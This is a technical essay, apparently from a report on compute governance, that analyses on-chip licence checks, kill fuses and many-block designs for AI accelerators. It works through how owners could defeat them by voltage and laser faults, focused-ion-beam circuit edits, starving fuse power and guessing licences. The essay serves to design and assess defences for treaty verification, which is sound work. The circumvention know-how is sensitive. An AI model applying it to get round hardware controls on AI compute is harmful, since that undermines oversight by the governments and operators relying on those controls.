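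A ceiling on the counter would limit hoarding further. A new licence would top up the allowance to a maximum of, say, one day's work. The right ceiling depends on how many chips the owner has. Training Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its series, took 30.84 million GPU-hours, or about 1.29 million chip-days, according to Meta's model card. A million H100s with one day's allowance each could do more than three-quarters of that work if it divided perfectly. With an hour's allowance each, they could do about 3 per cent.

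Licences with short allowances are risky when they come from another country, because a broken cable could stop a data centre. Petrie suggests that licences last long enough, for example several days, for operators to restore contact by another route. A module on the board avoids this problem and can sign a new licence every minute. If the owner removes it, the chip can do only about another minute's work. The module would itself need permission to keep signing, and that permission could expire on a calendar date. Petrie and Aarne already list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for flexHEG, and a separate module has room for a clock and a battery.

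### How much silicon the check takes

The circuit that verifies signatures accounts for most of the block. Petrie estimates that it needs about 9,000 logic gates, the small circuits that combine one or two bits at a time. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random-number generator may need only about 70 transistors. The block would make up about 5 in every 10 million of an H100's transistors.

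The share is smaller on a newer chip. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026), so one block would be about 1.2 parts in 10 million. Rubin has two computing dies, and giving each its own block would bring the share to about 2.4 parts in 10 million.

A complete check needs more than 9,000 gates, however. That figure comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, which describes an 8,958-gate processor for a 163-bit elliptic curve, the mathematical object behind this type of signature. The paper gives the time for one point multiplication, the main step in the calculation, but verifying a signature takes two, plus a hash of the message. A companion paper, *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (Wenger and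 Hutter, 2011), presents a complete verifier for a 192-bit curve, which takes 15,747 gates, or about 63,000 transistors.

Today's designers usually choose 256-bit curves, which need more memory and arithmetic. If a modern verifier took 25,000 gates, which is a guess, it would have 100,000 transistors, or about 3 parts in 10 million of a Rubin. The larger size hardly matters for a single block. With 10,000 blocks, the total would be about 1.25 per cent of an H100, compared with Petrie's 0.5 per cent, and 0.3 per cent of a Rubin.

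Wenger and Hutter's verifier needs about 1.4 million clock cycles per signature, which would take about 1.4 milliseconds at one gigahertz. That is easily fast enough to check a licence every minute.

The main difficulties are in design and manufacture. Petrie notes that accelerator designers would have to help substantially, that extra blocks complicate the physical layout, and that a flaw in a block could stop legitimate work. New hardware also takes years to reach data centres.

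### The shared-key version

A block can be smaller still if it shares a secret key with the authoriser. In Petrie's version, the block stores a 256-bit key in antifuses and checks each licence with AES, a standard encryption algorithm. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues describe a 2,400-gate AES circuit for 128-bit keys, about 15 per cent the size of Wenger and Hutter's verifier.

Petrie cites an even smaller size, 20 square micrometres for a protected AES core made with 40-nanometre technology, which is probably about a hundred times too small. Lan, of Singapore's Institute of Microelectronics, describes a compact core, also made with 40-nanometre technology, that occupies 1,800 square micrometres. Petrie's conclusion still holds, because even at that size one core would cover only about two millionths of an 820-square-millimetre die.

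The disadvantage is that the die now holds a secret key. An attacker might read it with laboratory instruments or infer it from small changes in the chip's power use, and could then forge licences. Moradi and colleagues added a defence against power measurements and found that some sophisticated attacks still worked. Petrie would give every block a different key, so that an extracted key unlocks only one block.

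The authoriser would then have to guard a list of the keys for every block on every chip, and whoever programmed the keys at the factory could copy them. That is a serious problem for a treaty if one of the parties makes the chips. Pairing each chip with a module on the board reduces the list to one key per chip, but both the chip and the module hold that key, so an attacker can target whichever is easier to open.

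A public key wired into the chip has none of these problems, since anyone may read it. Petrie includes shared-key blocks mainly in case quantum computers eventually break the public-key algorithms in common use, whose replacements were still under review when Petrie wrote.

### Small chips that already do this

No accelerator on the market is known to contain such a block. Ansari cites an assessment that rates the technological readiness of on-chip governance mechanisms as low because they lack working prototypes. Engineers have built similar checks on smaller chips, though, the oldest dating from 2005.

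The check runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures by loading a design file at power-on. On cheaper FPGAs the file was not encrypted, so a factory hired to build 1,000 products could copy it and build 2,000. Xilinx (2005), then a leading FPGA maker, published a design that works only with a small external security chip. The user's circuits start disabled. The FPGA sends a random number to the security chip, which hashes it with a secret key and returns the result. The FPGA does the same calculation and enables the circuits only if the results match.

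The small processor that runs the check takes up 5 per cent of a low-cost FPGA and connects to the security chip through a single pin, according to Analog Devices' *Xilinx® FPGA IFF Copy Protection with 1-Wire® SHA-1 Secure Memories*. The designer supplies one programmed security chip for each product it has ordered, so the factory cannot build extra units that work. A treaty could similarly limit the number of working accelerators by limiting the number of modules. Analog Devices warns that the challenge must be random, because a microcontroller could record the answer to a constant challenge and replay it in place of the security chip.

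Each security chip has its own key, which the FPGA computes from a master secret and the chip's serial number. The FPGA has to accept any serial number, so an emulator with one leaked key and its matching serial number should pass the check on every copy of the product. Analog Devices' conclusion that a leaked key affects only one device therefore seems too optimistic. Pairing the two chips would require each FPGA to accept only one particular security chip.

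The published design belongs in the start-up row of the table because the FPGA does not need the security chip after the check succeeds, unless the designer repeats the check. Xilinx warned that attackers might target the design file, which contains both the check and the key. Newer versions, such as those in Analog Devices' *Secure Your FPGA System Using a DeepCover Secure Authenticator*, replace the old hash function with SHA-256 or public-key signatures.

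The more recent *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) checks every job. It adds a gate to an FPGA that contains a small accelerator for running a language model. For each job, a separate board, acting as the authority, encrypts and authenticates all 12 settings the accelerator needs, together with a sequence number. The gate holds the whole job until it has checked the authentication code. It accepts only a sequence number higher than any before, records that number, and then writes the settings and starts the accelerator itself.

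In tests, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. A formal proof of the release logic covers every possible sequence of inputs. To check that the proof would catch errors, El-Hadedy planted 12 faults in the design one at a time, and the proof failed each time. The gate adds about 10 microseconds to each job, or between 0.5 and 1.4 per cent of the accelerator's running time.

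A simulation also showed why an approval has to cover the whole job. When the gate checked each setting separately, software could mix settings from two approved jobs, and in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts the accelerator started a job that nobody had approved. An accelerator licence likewise needs one signature covering both the nonce and the amount of work. If the authoriser signed them separately, an owner could attach a large amount from an old licence to a new nonce.

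El-Hadedy left the accelerator's own circuits unchanged, but the gate is on the same chip and is the processor's only route to the accelerator's controls. If the gate were a separate chip on the board, the owner could replace it like any other external module.

The tests also provide little evidence of security against a hostile owner. El-Hadedy assumes that the attacker controls only software, that physical attacks are excluded, and that a trusted party controls the key, the reset and the FPGA's configuration. A reset clears the key and the record of used sequence numbers, so anyone able to reset the gate and load a new key could approve their own jobs. The owner of an FPGA board can normally do both. On an accelerator with the public key in its wiring, a reset would clear the allowance but not the key.

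## Kill fuses and what must trigger them

A key check stops a chip when its allowance runs out, but a valid licence starts it again, so anyone who stole the signing key could restart every locked chip. To rule out a restart, a designer can add a kill fuse, an element on the die that permanently disables the chip once set. Whether the fuse helps an external module gate the chip depends on what sets it and where the energy to set it comes from.

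### How a set bit stops a circuit

An electrical fuse is a thin strip of metal or polysilicon, a conducting form of silicon. A strong current pushes atoms along the strip, an effect called electromigration, until a gap opens. An antifuse is usually an ordinary transistor with a very thin insulating layer. Its resistance is high until a high voltage breaks through the insulator and leaves a conducting path. Antifuses can also sit between two of the metal layers above the transistors. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a study of chips that work only with a secret key, notes that these memories, which can be written only once, need a higher voltage and large supporting circuits.

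A small circuit reads each fuse as 0 or 1. To let a fuse disable a multiplier, the designer can add one gate to each of the multiplier's output wires:

output = result AND (NOT fuse bit)

The result passes while the bit is 0, but once the bit is 1, the output is always 0. Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which the chip works only with a particular pattern of antifuses. This could be harder to undo, because an attacker would have to restore the right mixture of set and unset bits.

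A single fuse is too easy to repair. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes smartcards whose makers blew a fuse to close off the factory test mode. Attackers found the fuse and bridged it with two fine needles. The 2024 flexHEG report by Petrie and colleagues therefore proposes spreading thousands or millions of bits that can be set only once throughout the accelerator, each able to stop a component such as a multiplication circuit. If an attacker needed ten seconds to repair each bit, repairing a million would take about 116 days per chip.

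Petrie and colleagues lean towards antifuses, which are fairly simple to manufacture. Unlike flash memory, which stores its bits as electric charge, antifuses cannot be reset by adding electrons. Burying them far from the chip's surface would protect them further. Petrie and colleagues leave open whether an automated focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale, could repair the fuses quickly. An attacker would have to map the fuses only once, because they are in the same places on every die of a given design.

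The bits have to cover the whole chip because a partly damaged accelerator is still useful. If each multiplier had ten bits, any one of which could disable it, and each bit independently had a one in ten chance of failing to set, only one multiplier in ten billion would keep working. The failures would not be independent if all the fuses drew on the same power source, since one fault there would leave every multiplier working.

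### Self-destruct circuits in recent chips

Chip designers have built self-destruct circuits to protect keys rather than to disable accelerators. *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction*, by Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues, presented at the 2024 International Solid-State Circuits Conference, describes a transistor-based PUF that can destroy itself. Its error rate is about one key bit in 29,000.

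*Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024) describes a self-destruct circuit that raises the voltage on the lines that feed the key's transistors. The transistors are built for less than 1 volt and receive 2.5. The extra current opens gaps in the longest wires through electromigration, and the extra voltage breaks down the transistors' insulation, causing short circuits. The same two effects set fuses and antifuses.

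Destroying a key stops an accelerator only if the accelerator cannot work without that key. A designer could arrange this by having the chip use the key whenever it sets up instruction encryption with its module. Destroying the small array that holds the key would take much less energy than setting a million bits across the die, but an attacker would also have only that array to shield from the destructive voltage.

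### A command that never arrives

In the simplest design, the module monitors the accelerator and sends a command to set the fuses if the owner breaks the rules. The owner can defeat this by switching off the server, removing the module and switching the server on again. The chip then never receives the command and keeps working. In terms of the replacement argument, silence is one of the signals in A(s) that let the chip do useful work, so the owner does not need an emulator.

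Requiring a signature on the kill command prevents a stranger from destroying the chips, but it does not stop an owner from keeping them running, because the owner has no reason to forge that command.

Pay-television companies had the same problem. *Tamper Resistance* describes early systems that gave each customer a card with access to every channel, then broadcast messages cancelling the channels the customer had not paid for. Customers put a device between the card and the decoder that discarded those messages, so they could cancel a subscription and keep watching. Attackers used the same method on German phone cards.

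A fuse that sets on command is still useful when the owner cooperates. If a treaty required states to give up some of their accelerators, inspectors could watch an operator set the fuses and then test the chips.

### Missing permission and broken enclosures

Instead, a counter on the die can detect when the allowance has run out, and another circuit on the die can then set the fuses. Removing the module no longer prevents this, because new permissions stop arriving without it. However, the energy to set the fuses still comes from the board, which the owner controls.

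A breach trigger uses sensors in an enclosure to detect an attack and signal the die to set its fuses. Petrie and colleagues suggest that capacitors near the fuses supply the energy, so that cutting outside power at that moment does not stop the fuses from being set. Losing power from the enclosure's battery also sets the fuses.

The weak point is the signal between the enclosure and the die. If the wire carries a signal only after a breach, an attacker can cut it first. If it carries a constant "intact" voltage, an attacker can supply that voltage. *Tamper Resistance* describes attackers doing this to smartcards by holding the sensor line at the supply voltage with a needle, although the method is fragile. A die diverted before it is enclosed never receives a breach signal.

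A PUF in the enclosure's wall solves these problems better than an alarm, because cutting the wall destroys the key and there is no warning signal to block. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) notes that operators can also switch such a device off completely. But the die has to request the PUF's key and check the answer, so this is another form of key check.

| Trigger | Where the sensing happens | Where the decision happens | Source of energy | What the attacker can withhold |
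|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Module | Module | Board | The command |
| Missing permission | Die | Die | Board | The voltage that sets the fuses |
| Breach signal | Enclosure | Enclosure or die | Capacitors or a battery inside the enclosure | The signal, if the attacker reaches the wire first; the whole enclosure, if the chip never had one |

### Starving the fuses

Setting an antifuse takes several volts, while the chip's arithmetic circuits run on about 1 volt or less. An attacker may therefore be able to stop a kill fuse from being set by cutting off the higher voltage, and still leave the chip working. Petrie notes the same weakness in antifuses that count licences. Petrie expects the higher voltage to come from a charge pump, a circuit that builds a high voltage from a lower one, and expects several security blocks to share it. The attacker would then have fewer circuits to disable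 than if each block had its own charge pump.

According to *Tamper Resistance*, early smartcards received the voltage needed to change their memory through a separate contact. Some payphone cards stored the remaining call units in that memory, and users who covered the contact with sticky tape could make calls without using up units. Manufacturers then moved the voltage source onto the chip, but an attacker could destroy that circuit with a laser.

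An attacker can also disable a defence by lowering the main supply voltage. *Protection Against Physical Attacks Through Self-Destructive Polymorphic Latch* (Cannon, Farheen et al.) describes attacks that reduce a chip's voltage until its protective circuits stop working while its memory still holds data. An accelerator could do no useful work in that state, but the attacker could disable the fuse circuit before restoring the voltage.

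Storing the energy next to the fuses in advance makes starvation harder, but the amount needed grows with the number of bits. A capacitor that discharges from voltage V₁ to V₂ releases

E = ½ × C × (V₁² − V₂²)

where C is its capacitance. Suppose setting one antifuse takes a tenth of a microjoule, which is a guess, and needs at least 5 volts. A million bits would then need 0.1 joules. A capacitor charged to 6 volts would need a capacitance of about 18,000 microfarads, which means a part roughly the size of a thumb. Ten thousand bits would need only about 180 microfarads, which fits easily beside a chip. The million bits that make repair slow therefore also make the energy supply larger and easier to find.

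### Off by default

If a chip runs until some step disables it, an attacker can keep it running by withholding whatever that step needs, such as a message, a voltage or a stored charge. If the chip instead stays off until another step enables it, withholding anything leaves it off. The attacker also cannot withhold the power for the arithmetic circuits without stopping the computation.

The chip should therefore be off by default. Designers can check this by confirming that it stops when any outside signal or supply is missing. The usage allowance follows this rule because it starts at zero and has to be filled.

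Fuses can then be a second, permanent step. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip first stops its arithmetic units, and a separate circuit might then set the fuses. The chip stays locked even if an attacker deprives the fuses of the power needed to set them. Once they are set, even a stolen signing key cannot unlock the chip.

The order of steps also matters inside the check. On some smartcards, an attacker who had disabled the memory voltage could try every possible PIN, because the card could not record wrong guesses. *Tamper Resistance* advises programmers to subtract an attempt before checking the PIN, confirm that the count changed, and restore the attempt only if the PIN is correct. The same order helps Petrie's block without a random-number generator, which counts its licences by setting one antifuse for each. If the block sets the antifuse and reads it back before adding to the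 allowance, an owner who cuts off the high voltage cannot increase it.

*CODIC* (2021) describes one of two memory designs that already lose their contents by default. The memory module erases itself whenever power returns, without an outside command. Starting the module at a low voltage does not prevent this, because its detector responds to any rise in voltage from zero. The circuit that starts the module is in the same controller that handles its normal operations, so disabling that controller would make the memory useless.

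Cannon and colleagues designed a latch, a circuit that stores one bit, which destroys its own data when the supply voltage drops. Its gates change function at low voltage, and if the clock has stopped, both of the latch's outputs go to 1, a combination that represents no valid data. The same few transistors detect the voltage drop and destroy the data, so an attacker cannot disable one function without the other, and the response needs no stored energy. The latch lost its data in 91 per cent of simulated attacks. A usage allowance stored in such latches would probably be lost if an attacker lowered the voltage to disable the check. The chip would have to read the invalid state as zero, because a counter of all ones would otherwise represent a full allowance.

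Setting the fuses as soon as permission runs out would still be a bad idea. A broken network cable could destroy a data centre's accelerators, while a state that planned to cheat could disable the fuse voltage beforehand. Waiting a month would protect honest operators, but the chip would have to measure that month, and the owner could unplug the chip. It makes more sense to rely on the key check when permission is missing and to set the fuses only after a breach signal or an explicit signed order. That order doesn't need to bind the chip to its module, because the key check already does that.

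### Recording a module's key

Fuses can also record which module an accelerator belongs to, as in the pairing arrangement described earlier. Technicians only need to write a 256-bit hash of the module's public key. Each time the accelerator starts, the module sends the full key and the die checks it against the hash. According to Ansari, Nvidia already fuses keys into its H100 chips during manufacture, so this manufacturing step is not new.

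The public key is not secret, so it does no harm that an electron microscope can show which ordinary fuses have blown. The danger is that an owner replaces the key. An antifuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back, so an owner who gained control of the writing circuit could only add ones. About 128 of the 256 bits in the stored hash are already 1, and the hash of a substitute key would need a 1 in all of those places. The chance that a random key fits is about one in 2¹²⁸, far too small for a search to succeed. Designers should still disable the writing circuit with another fuse, since a saboteur could ruin the chip by adding ones.

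A chip with blank fuses should not work, because otherwise a chip diverted before pairing would be unrestricted. The chip also needs to check who is writing the first key, or a thief could pair a blank chip with a home-made module. It could do this by accepting only a first key signed by an authority whose public key is hardwired into the chip.

Pairing also means that a broken module can make a working accelerator useless. If 0.5 per cent of modules fail each year and each die can hold only one module's key, an owner of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 2,500 of them over five years. Space for one replacement key would reduce the loss to about 30, the number expected to have two module failures. Each extra key takes only a few hundred more fuses.

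An owner could report a working module as broken, get a replacement, and take the first module apart to look for its private key while the replacement kept the accelerator running. The die should therefore set a fuse that cancels the old key, read the fuse back, and only then accept the new key. Inspectors should also collect the old module.

### Comparing fuses with the key check

| | Kill fuse | Key check |
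|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Permanent | A new licence restarts the chip, unless the authoriser has lost the signing key |
| False alarm | Destroys a working accelerator | Stops work until a new licence arrives |
| Abuse by whoever holds the trigger | Can destroy other people's accelerators | Can stop them for as long as it withholds licences |
| Behaviour without power | Cannot set without stored energy, and the chip works again when power returns | The allowance is lost, and the chip is locked when power returns |
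| Binds by itself | No; it needs the die to detect a missing permission | Yes, if the owner cannot bypass the check or obtain the private key |

False alarms are a problem for existing devices. *Tamper Resistance* notes that aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, so shippers cannot reliably send a security module that destroys itself when it freezes. Anderson's team bought modules online that were dead on arrival. Moore describes a Columbia University detector that senses a probe touching a circuit board. It raised false alarms when hot and missed real attacks when cold, until its designers added a temperature sensor to adjust its threshold. Accelerators go from cold storage to high operating temperatures, so a fuse triggered by such a detector could destroy chips that were not under attack.

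A chip can also respond by slowing down instead of stopping. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that limit how much of a chip's hardware a program can use. Cutting the available resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The circuits need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, which store one bit each, and the chip settles at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or 5 to 80 microseconds at one gigahertz. A chip could slow down as its allowance ran low, which would warn an honest operator that licences were not arriving. Slowing down would be too mild a response to gate a large stock of accelerators.

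Licences and fuses both carry the political risk of letting states stop a rival's chips. The risk is greater with fuses, because states can settle a licence dispute and restart the chips, but they cannot restore chips whose fuses have set. Requiring signatures from several governments would spread the power, though Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. One option is to require more signatures for setting fuses than for issuing licences. For example, three of five governments could approve continued use, but setting fuses would require all five.

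## Protecting the check from removal

Once the die checks for permission, moving the chip to a new board no longer bypasses the restriction. The owner has to defeat the check in the silicon. A fault attack disturbs the chip during the check to produce a wrong result, without changing the circuit. A circuit edit physically alters the die so that the chip runs regardless of the check's result.

### Faults during the check

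A digital circuit works correctly only while its voltage and timing stay within limits. A brief dip in the supply voltage or a flash of laser light on the right transistors can flip a stored bit or make a processor skip an instruction. A signature check ends in a single yes or no, so an attacker who can flip that result can bypass the check without forging a signature.

Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, used voltage faults to bypass the entire boot security of an Nvidia chip found in Tesla's autopilot and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system. Microsoft's Xbox One took much longer to defeat. Its start-up code checked two kinds of signature and added random delays to make faults harder to time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes how Markus Gaasedelen defeated it in 2026, about 12 years after its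 release. The attack needs two faults in the same start-up, each of which works about 1 per cent of the time, so it succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. Gaasedelen restarted the console automatically, up to millions of times, to find the right settings. According to Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, Gaasedelen calls the attack unpatchable because the weakness is in the silicon.

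A low chance of success is therefore weak protection when an attacker can restart the chip and try again after each failure. Fault detectors do not always stop an attack either. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) attacked a Raspberry Pi microcontroller whose fault detectors were at their most sensitive setting. The chip stores its "debugging disabled" setting in eight copies and obeys it if at least three are set. But a single register can override that setting while the chip is running, so Plin bypassed all eight copies by changing the register with a laser. The equipment cost about $250,000, and the attack required opening the back of the chip.

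An accelerator with one security block would have the same weakness, however strong its cryptography.

### Editing the circuit

Chip engineers routinely use the focused ion beam, mentioned earlier as a way to repair fuses, to cut or join wires on a finished chip so that they can test a correction before paying for new manufacturing masks. An attacker could use the same tool to disconnect a security block from the logic it controls.

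Petrie argues that this is hard on the most advanced chips, because their features are smaller than the most common ion-beam tools can resolve. Commercial work suggests it is hard but possible. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) reports successful edits on 7-nanometre chips, a generation or so before the H100. The laboratory puts the cost at hundreds or thousands of dollars and the time at hours, and says it can copy a proven edit onto hundreds of devices. The edit needs a spot on the chip with enough clearance. *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy* also describes an edit at 7 nanometres, with a method that only slightly changed the electrical behaviour of nearby components.

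O'Gara and colleagues note that ion-beam tools, which could be used to remove the check, are getting cheaper. But chip makers are making such edits harder by moving power wiring to the back of the die, which is often the easiest side to edit from because the front has many layers of wiring. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* explains that engineers currently thin the silicon on the back to find faults, and that doing so on these newer chips would destroy the power connections. The company sells a tool meant to open small windows instead.

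If a single block performs the check, the attacker needs only one successful circuit edit per chip. If that edit cost $2,000, it would add 4 per cent to the price of a $50,000 accelerator, less than the earlier estimate for moving the chip to a new board. Failed edits would not be a serious problem either, since Niles and Kee (2010) reported success rates above 90 per cent on older chips in *Success! Case Studies of 90+% Yield for 65nm/40nm Full-Thickness Backside Circuit Edit*.

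### Thousands of blocks

Petrie proposes making the attacker succeed thousands of times on the same chip. Each accelerator would contain up to 10,000 independent security blocks of the kind described earlier, each controlling a different piece of essential logic. Together they would take about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. Petrie would place the security circuits next to the logic they control, so that a misdirected beam damages something the attacker needs.

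If each edit independently leaves the chip intact with probability p, the chip survives n edits with probability pⁿ. An attacker who has to disable half of 10,000 blocks, with one edit per block, and damages the chip once in a thousand edits would succeed on about 0.7 per cent of chips (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰).

| Chance that one edit leaves the chip intact | After 50 edits | After 1,000 edits | After 5,000 edits |
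|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 95% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 90% | 61% |

The 99.9 per cent figure is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. The available measurements are lower. Novel, Demenev and Ferrario (2024), in *Research by Fondazione Bruno Kessler on Strategies to Improve the Yield*, used an ion beam to repair chips with 32 identical channels. Cutting one buried wire could repair a faulty channel, and the share of working channels rose from 48 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Practice removed many failures, but most of those that remained came from electrical discharges, which Novel and colleagues consider inherent in the process. At that level of reliability, at least one of even 50 edits on a chip would nearly always fail. But these were small batches, and a state could spend years improving the method.

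The calculation also assumes that edits fail independently. Suppose the tool is well aligned on half the chips, where 99.99 per cent of edits succeed, and badly aligned on the other half, where 99.81 per cent do. The average success rate is still 99.9 per cent, but now about 30 per cent of the chips survive 5,000 edits, because the failures are concentrated in the badly aligned half.

The damage from a failed edit also matters. In the experiment by Novel and colleagues, the other channels usually kept working after one was ruined. If each failed edit disables only one multiplier, an attacker who makes 10,000 edits with a 99.9 per cent success rate loses about ten multipliers and keeps a useful chip. Petrie expects any broken part to make the whole computation faulty, which is more plausible for blocks that control shared wiring or instructions than for blocks that each control one of thousands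 of identical units.

Time is the more dependable obstacle. If each edit took ten minutes, the 5,000 edits for one chip would occupy a machine for about 35 days. Removing the check from 10,000 chips in a year would take about 950 machines. At $100 an edit, each chip would cost $500,000 to edit, about ten times its black-market price.

### Faults and many blocks

The same arithmetic does not hold for faults, because an attacker can repeat them. If a fault on the shared power supply reached 5,000 blocks at once and made each one accept a false licence one time in 10,000, the combined rate in the Xbox attack, no single fault would come close to unlocking the whole chip. But a block that has accepted a false licence keeps its allowance while the chip is idle, so the attacker can repeat the fault until every block has accepted one. That would take about 91,000 attempts on average, or 25 hours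 at one attempt per second. Doubling the number of blocks would add only about 8 per cent to that time.

Petrie suggests randomising the timing of the checks and adding detector circuits that reset the allowance to zero when they sense a fault. The reset matters most, and the detector need not be very good. If it noticed only one fault in a hundred and reset the block's allowance each time, about 99 per cent of the blocks would be locked at any moment. However, the attacker would look for faults that the detector always misses.

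A laser affects one small area, so detectors in other blocks would not notice it, but the attacker would have to work on one block at a time. With the same odds and ten attempts a second, 5,000 blocks would take about 58 days, for one day's use if a licence covers one day's work. The attacker would do better to aim at the allowance counter, where flipping a high bit could add years of permitted work. Petrie proposes several redundant counters in each block, which would help if the block stopped whenever they disagreed.

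### Flaws that all the blocks share

If every block has the same design, a single logic error lets an attacker bypass them all without any physical attack. Petrie therefore wants several independently designed types of block on each chip, in more than one physical layout, with designs small enough for auditors to check mathematically. But the chip works only if every type accepts its licence, so an error in any type could also stop an honest owner's chips.

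Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid fees would mostly look for weak firmware or logic errors. Well-funded groups outside government could measure the chip's power use and induce faults. States could edit circuits, but Ansari considers this economically implausible for thousands of chips and sees a greater danger in states tampering with the design or manufacture. One change to the masks could disconnect every block on every chip in a production run, however many blocks each chip has. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that growing chip complexity makes hidden changes harder to find as well as harder to make.

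No one has reported building a chip with Petrie's blocks, so nobody has tested how they withstand faults or edits. The closest work is Forzani's 2026 Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, which adds a kill switch to two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepts a 64-byte message, checks it against a secret key and a counter that blocks repeats, and then disables or slows the GPU. It would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's die and needs about 1,376 clock cycles per message. Forzani verified the circuit description, before any layout or manufacture. The circuit is a single unit that acts when a message arrives, so an owner could keep the chip running by blocking the message.

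Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block once designers add fault detectors and protection against power measurements. The public-key version has no secret to protect from such measurements, but it still needs the fault detectors. Even at 200,000 transistors each, five times Petrie's figure, 10,000 blocks would use 2.5 per cent of an H100's transistors.

### Earlier attempts to lock chips

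Engineers have tried to lock chips for nearly twenty years, mainly to stop contract factories from making and selling extra copies. In 2007, Yousra Alkabani and Farinaz Koushanfar proposed active metering, in which tiny manufacturing differences make each chip start in its own unpredictable state. Only the designer can work out the inputs that lead from there to normal operation, so a factory has to ask the designer to unlock each chip. The check happens at activation, so it would not stop an owner who broke the rules later.

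The following year, Koushanfar, Jarrod Roy and Igor Markov proposed a form of what is now called logic locking. The designer adds gates to the circuit, each connected to one bit of a secret key. A wrong bit inverts a signal, so the chip produces wrong results.

In 2015, Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik showed that an attacker with the circuit's layout and one unlocked chip could usually recover the key. Their program searches for an input on which two keys would give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the unlocked chip and rules out every key that gives the wrong answer. After a few rounds, all the remaining keys work. The attack defeated 418 of 441 locked circuits, including some locked with each of the six methods they tested.

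Later designs made each input rule out only about one key, so the search would take impractically long. As a result, a chip with a wrong key made mistakes on very few inputs. An accelerator locked this way would be almost fully usable without the right key, because an occasional bad multiplication hardly affects a neural network. Attackers also learned to find and remove the added circuits, and others attacked the stored key itself with laboratory instruments. *Defense-in-Depth*, the 2019 study cited earlier, concluded that no countermeasure stopped all the known types of attack and recommended layering several.

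In 2025, researchers were still publishing new logic-locking methods and new attacks on them, and no method had become a standard. The designs proposed for AI accelerators in 2025 and 2026 use standard cryptography instead. A logic-locking key is a fixed secret that the chip needs every time, like the fixed password discussed earlier. Petrie's main block contains no secret for an attacker to recover and requires a different answer each time.

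### Guessing the answer without cryptography

Petrie's backup block does rely on a stored secret. Each licence must contain 50 of the block's 10,000 secret bits. Petrie estimates that guessing a licence would take about a year, assuming an eavesdropper has learned half of the secret and tries every combination of the 25 bits still unknown in a typical request.

That is right for one typical request, but the attacker may see many requests, and some are much easier than others. If the block makes a new nonce after every wrong guess, the easy requests produce most of the successes. At each position, the attacker knows the bit half the time, and guesses correctly half of the rest of the time, so the chance of a correct bit is

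½ + ½ × ½ = ¾

The average chance of getting all 50 right is (¾)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. At one guess a second, an attacker would need about 20 days on average, not a year. This estimate assumes that the block chooses positions independently and that the attacker can see which ones it has chosen.

Licences last a month in this scheme, so an attacker at that point could guess them faster than the block used them up. Extra blocks would not add much time, because the attacker can guess licences for all of them at once. With 1,000 blocks, the attacker would unlock the last one after about 150 days on average.

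Petrie's estimate is also too pessimistic because a hundred licences reveal 5,000 different bits only if no position comes up twice. With random positions, they reveal about 3,940, and it takes about 139 licences to reveal half the bits. Five years of monthly licences is only 60. The table shows the average time to guess one licence, assuming that a guess and a new nonce each take one second.

| Licences seen | Share of the secret known | New nonce after every wrong guess | Same nonce until a guess is right |
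|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 26% | 350 years | 17 days |
| 100 | 39% | 2.2 years | 14 hours |
| 139 | 50% | 20 days | 1.5 hours |

The last column is much worse because the attacker can restart the chip until an easy request appears, then try every possibility for that request. The block should therefore discard its nonce after each wrong guess. The authoriser should also limit how many licences it issues to each block, because an owner could claim frequent restarts to collect more of the secret.

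Longer licences and secrets solve most of the problem. With 64-bit licences and a 12,800-bit secret, guessing would take about three years even if half of the secret were known. With 100-bit licences and a 20,000-bit secret, it would take about 100,000 years, or more than six months if the block allowed repeated guesses at the same nonce. Lengthening the delay between guesses increases these times only in proportion to the delay. Longer secrets need more antifuses, and 1,000 blocks of the largest size would need 20 million on each chip.

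### When the algorithm ages

A circuit that verifies one kind of signature cannot switch to another. Ansari notes that if experts stop trusting an algorithm built into hardware, the hardware must be replaced. Software can usually change its algorithm with an update.

For a key check, a broken algorithm is worse than a broken block. The public key is on every chip, so anyone who could work out the private key from it could sign valid licences for all of them, without using a laser or an ion beam. Even 10,000 blocks would all accept those licences if they used the same algorithm.

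Elliptic-curve signatures, which Petrie's main block uses, face a known threat of this kind. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one, using an extension of a method Peter Shor published in 1994. No such computer is known to exist, and nobody can say with confidence when one will be built.

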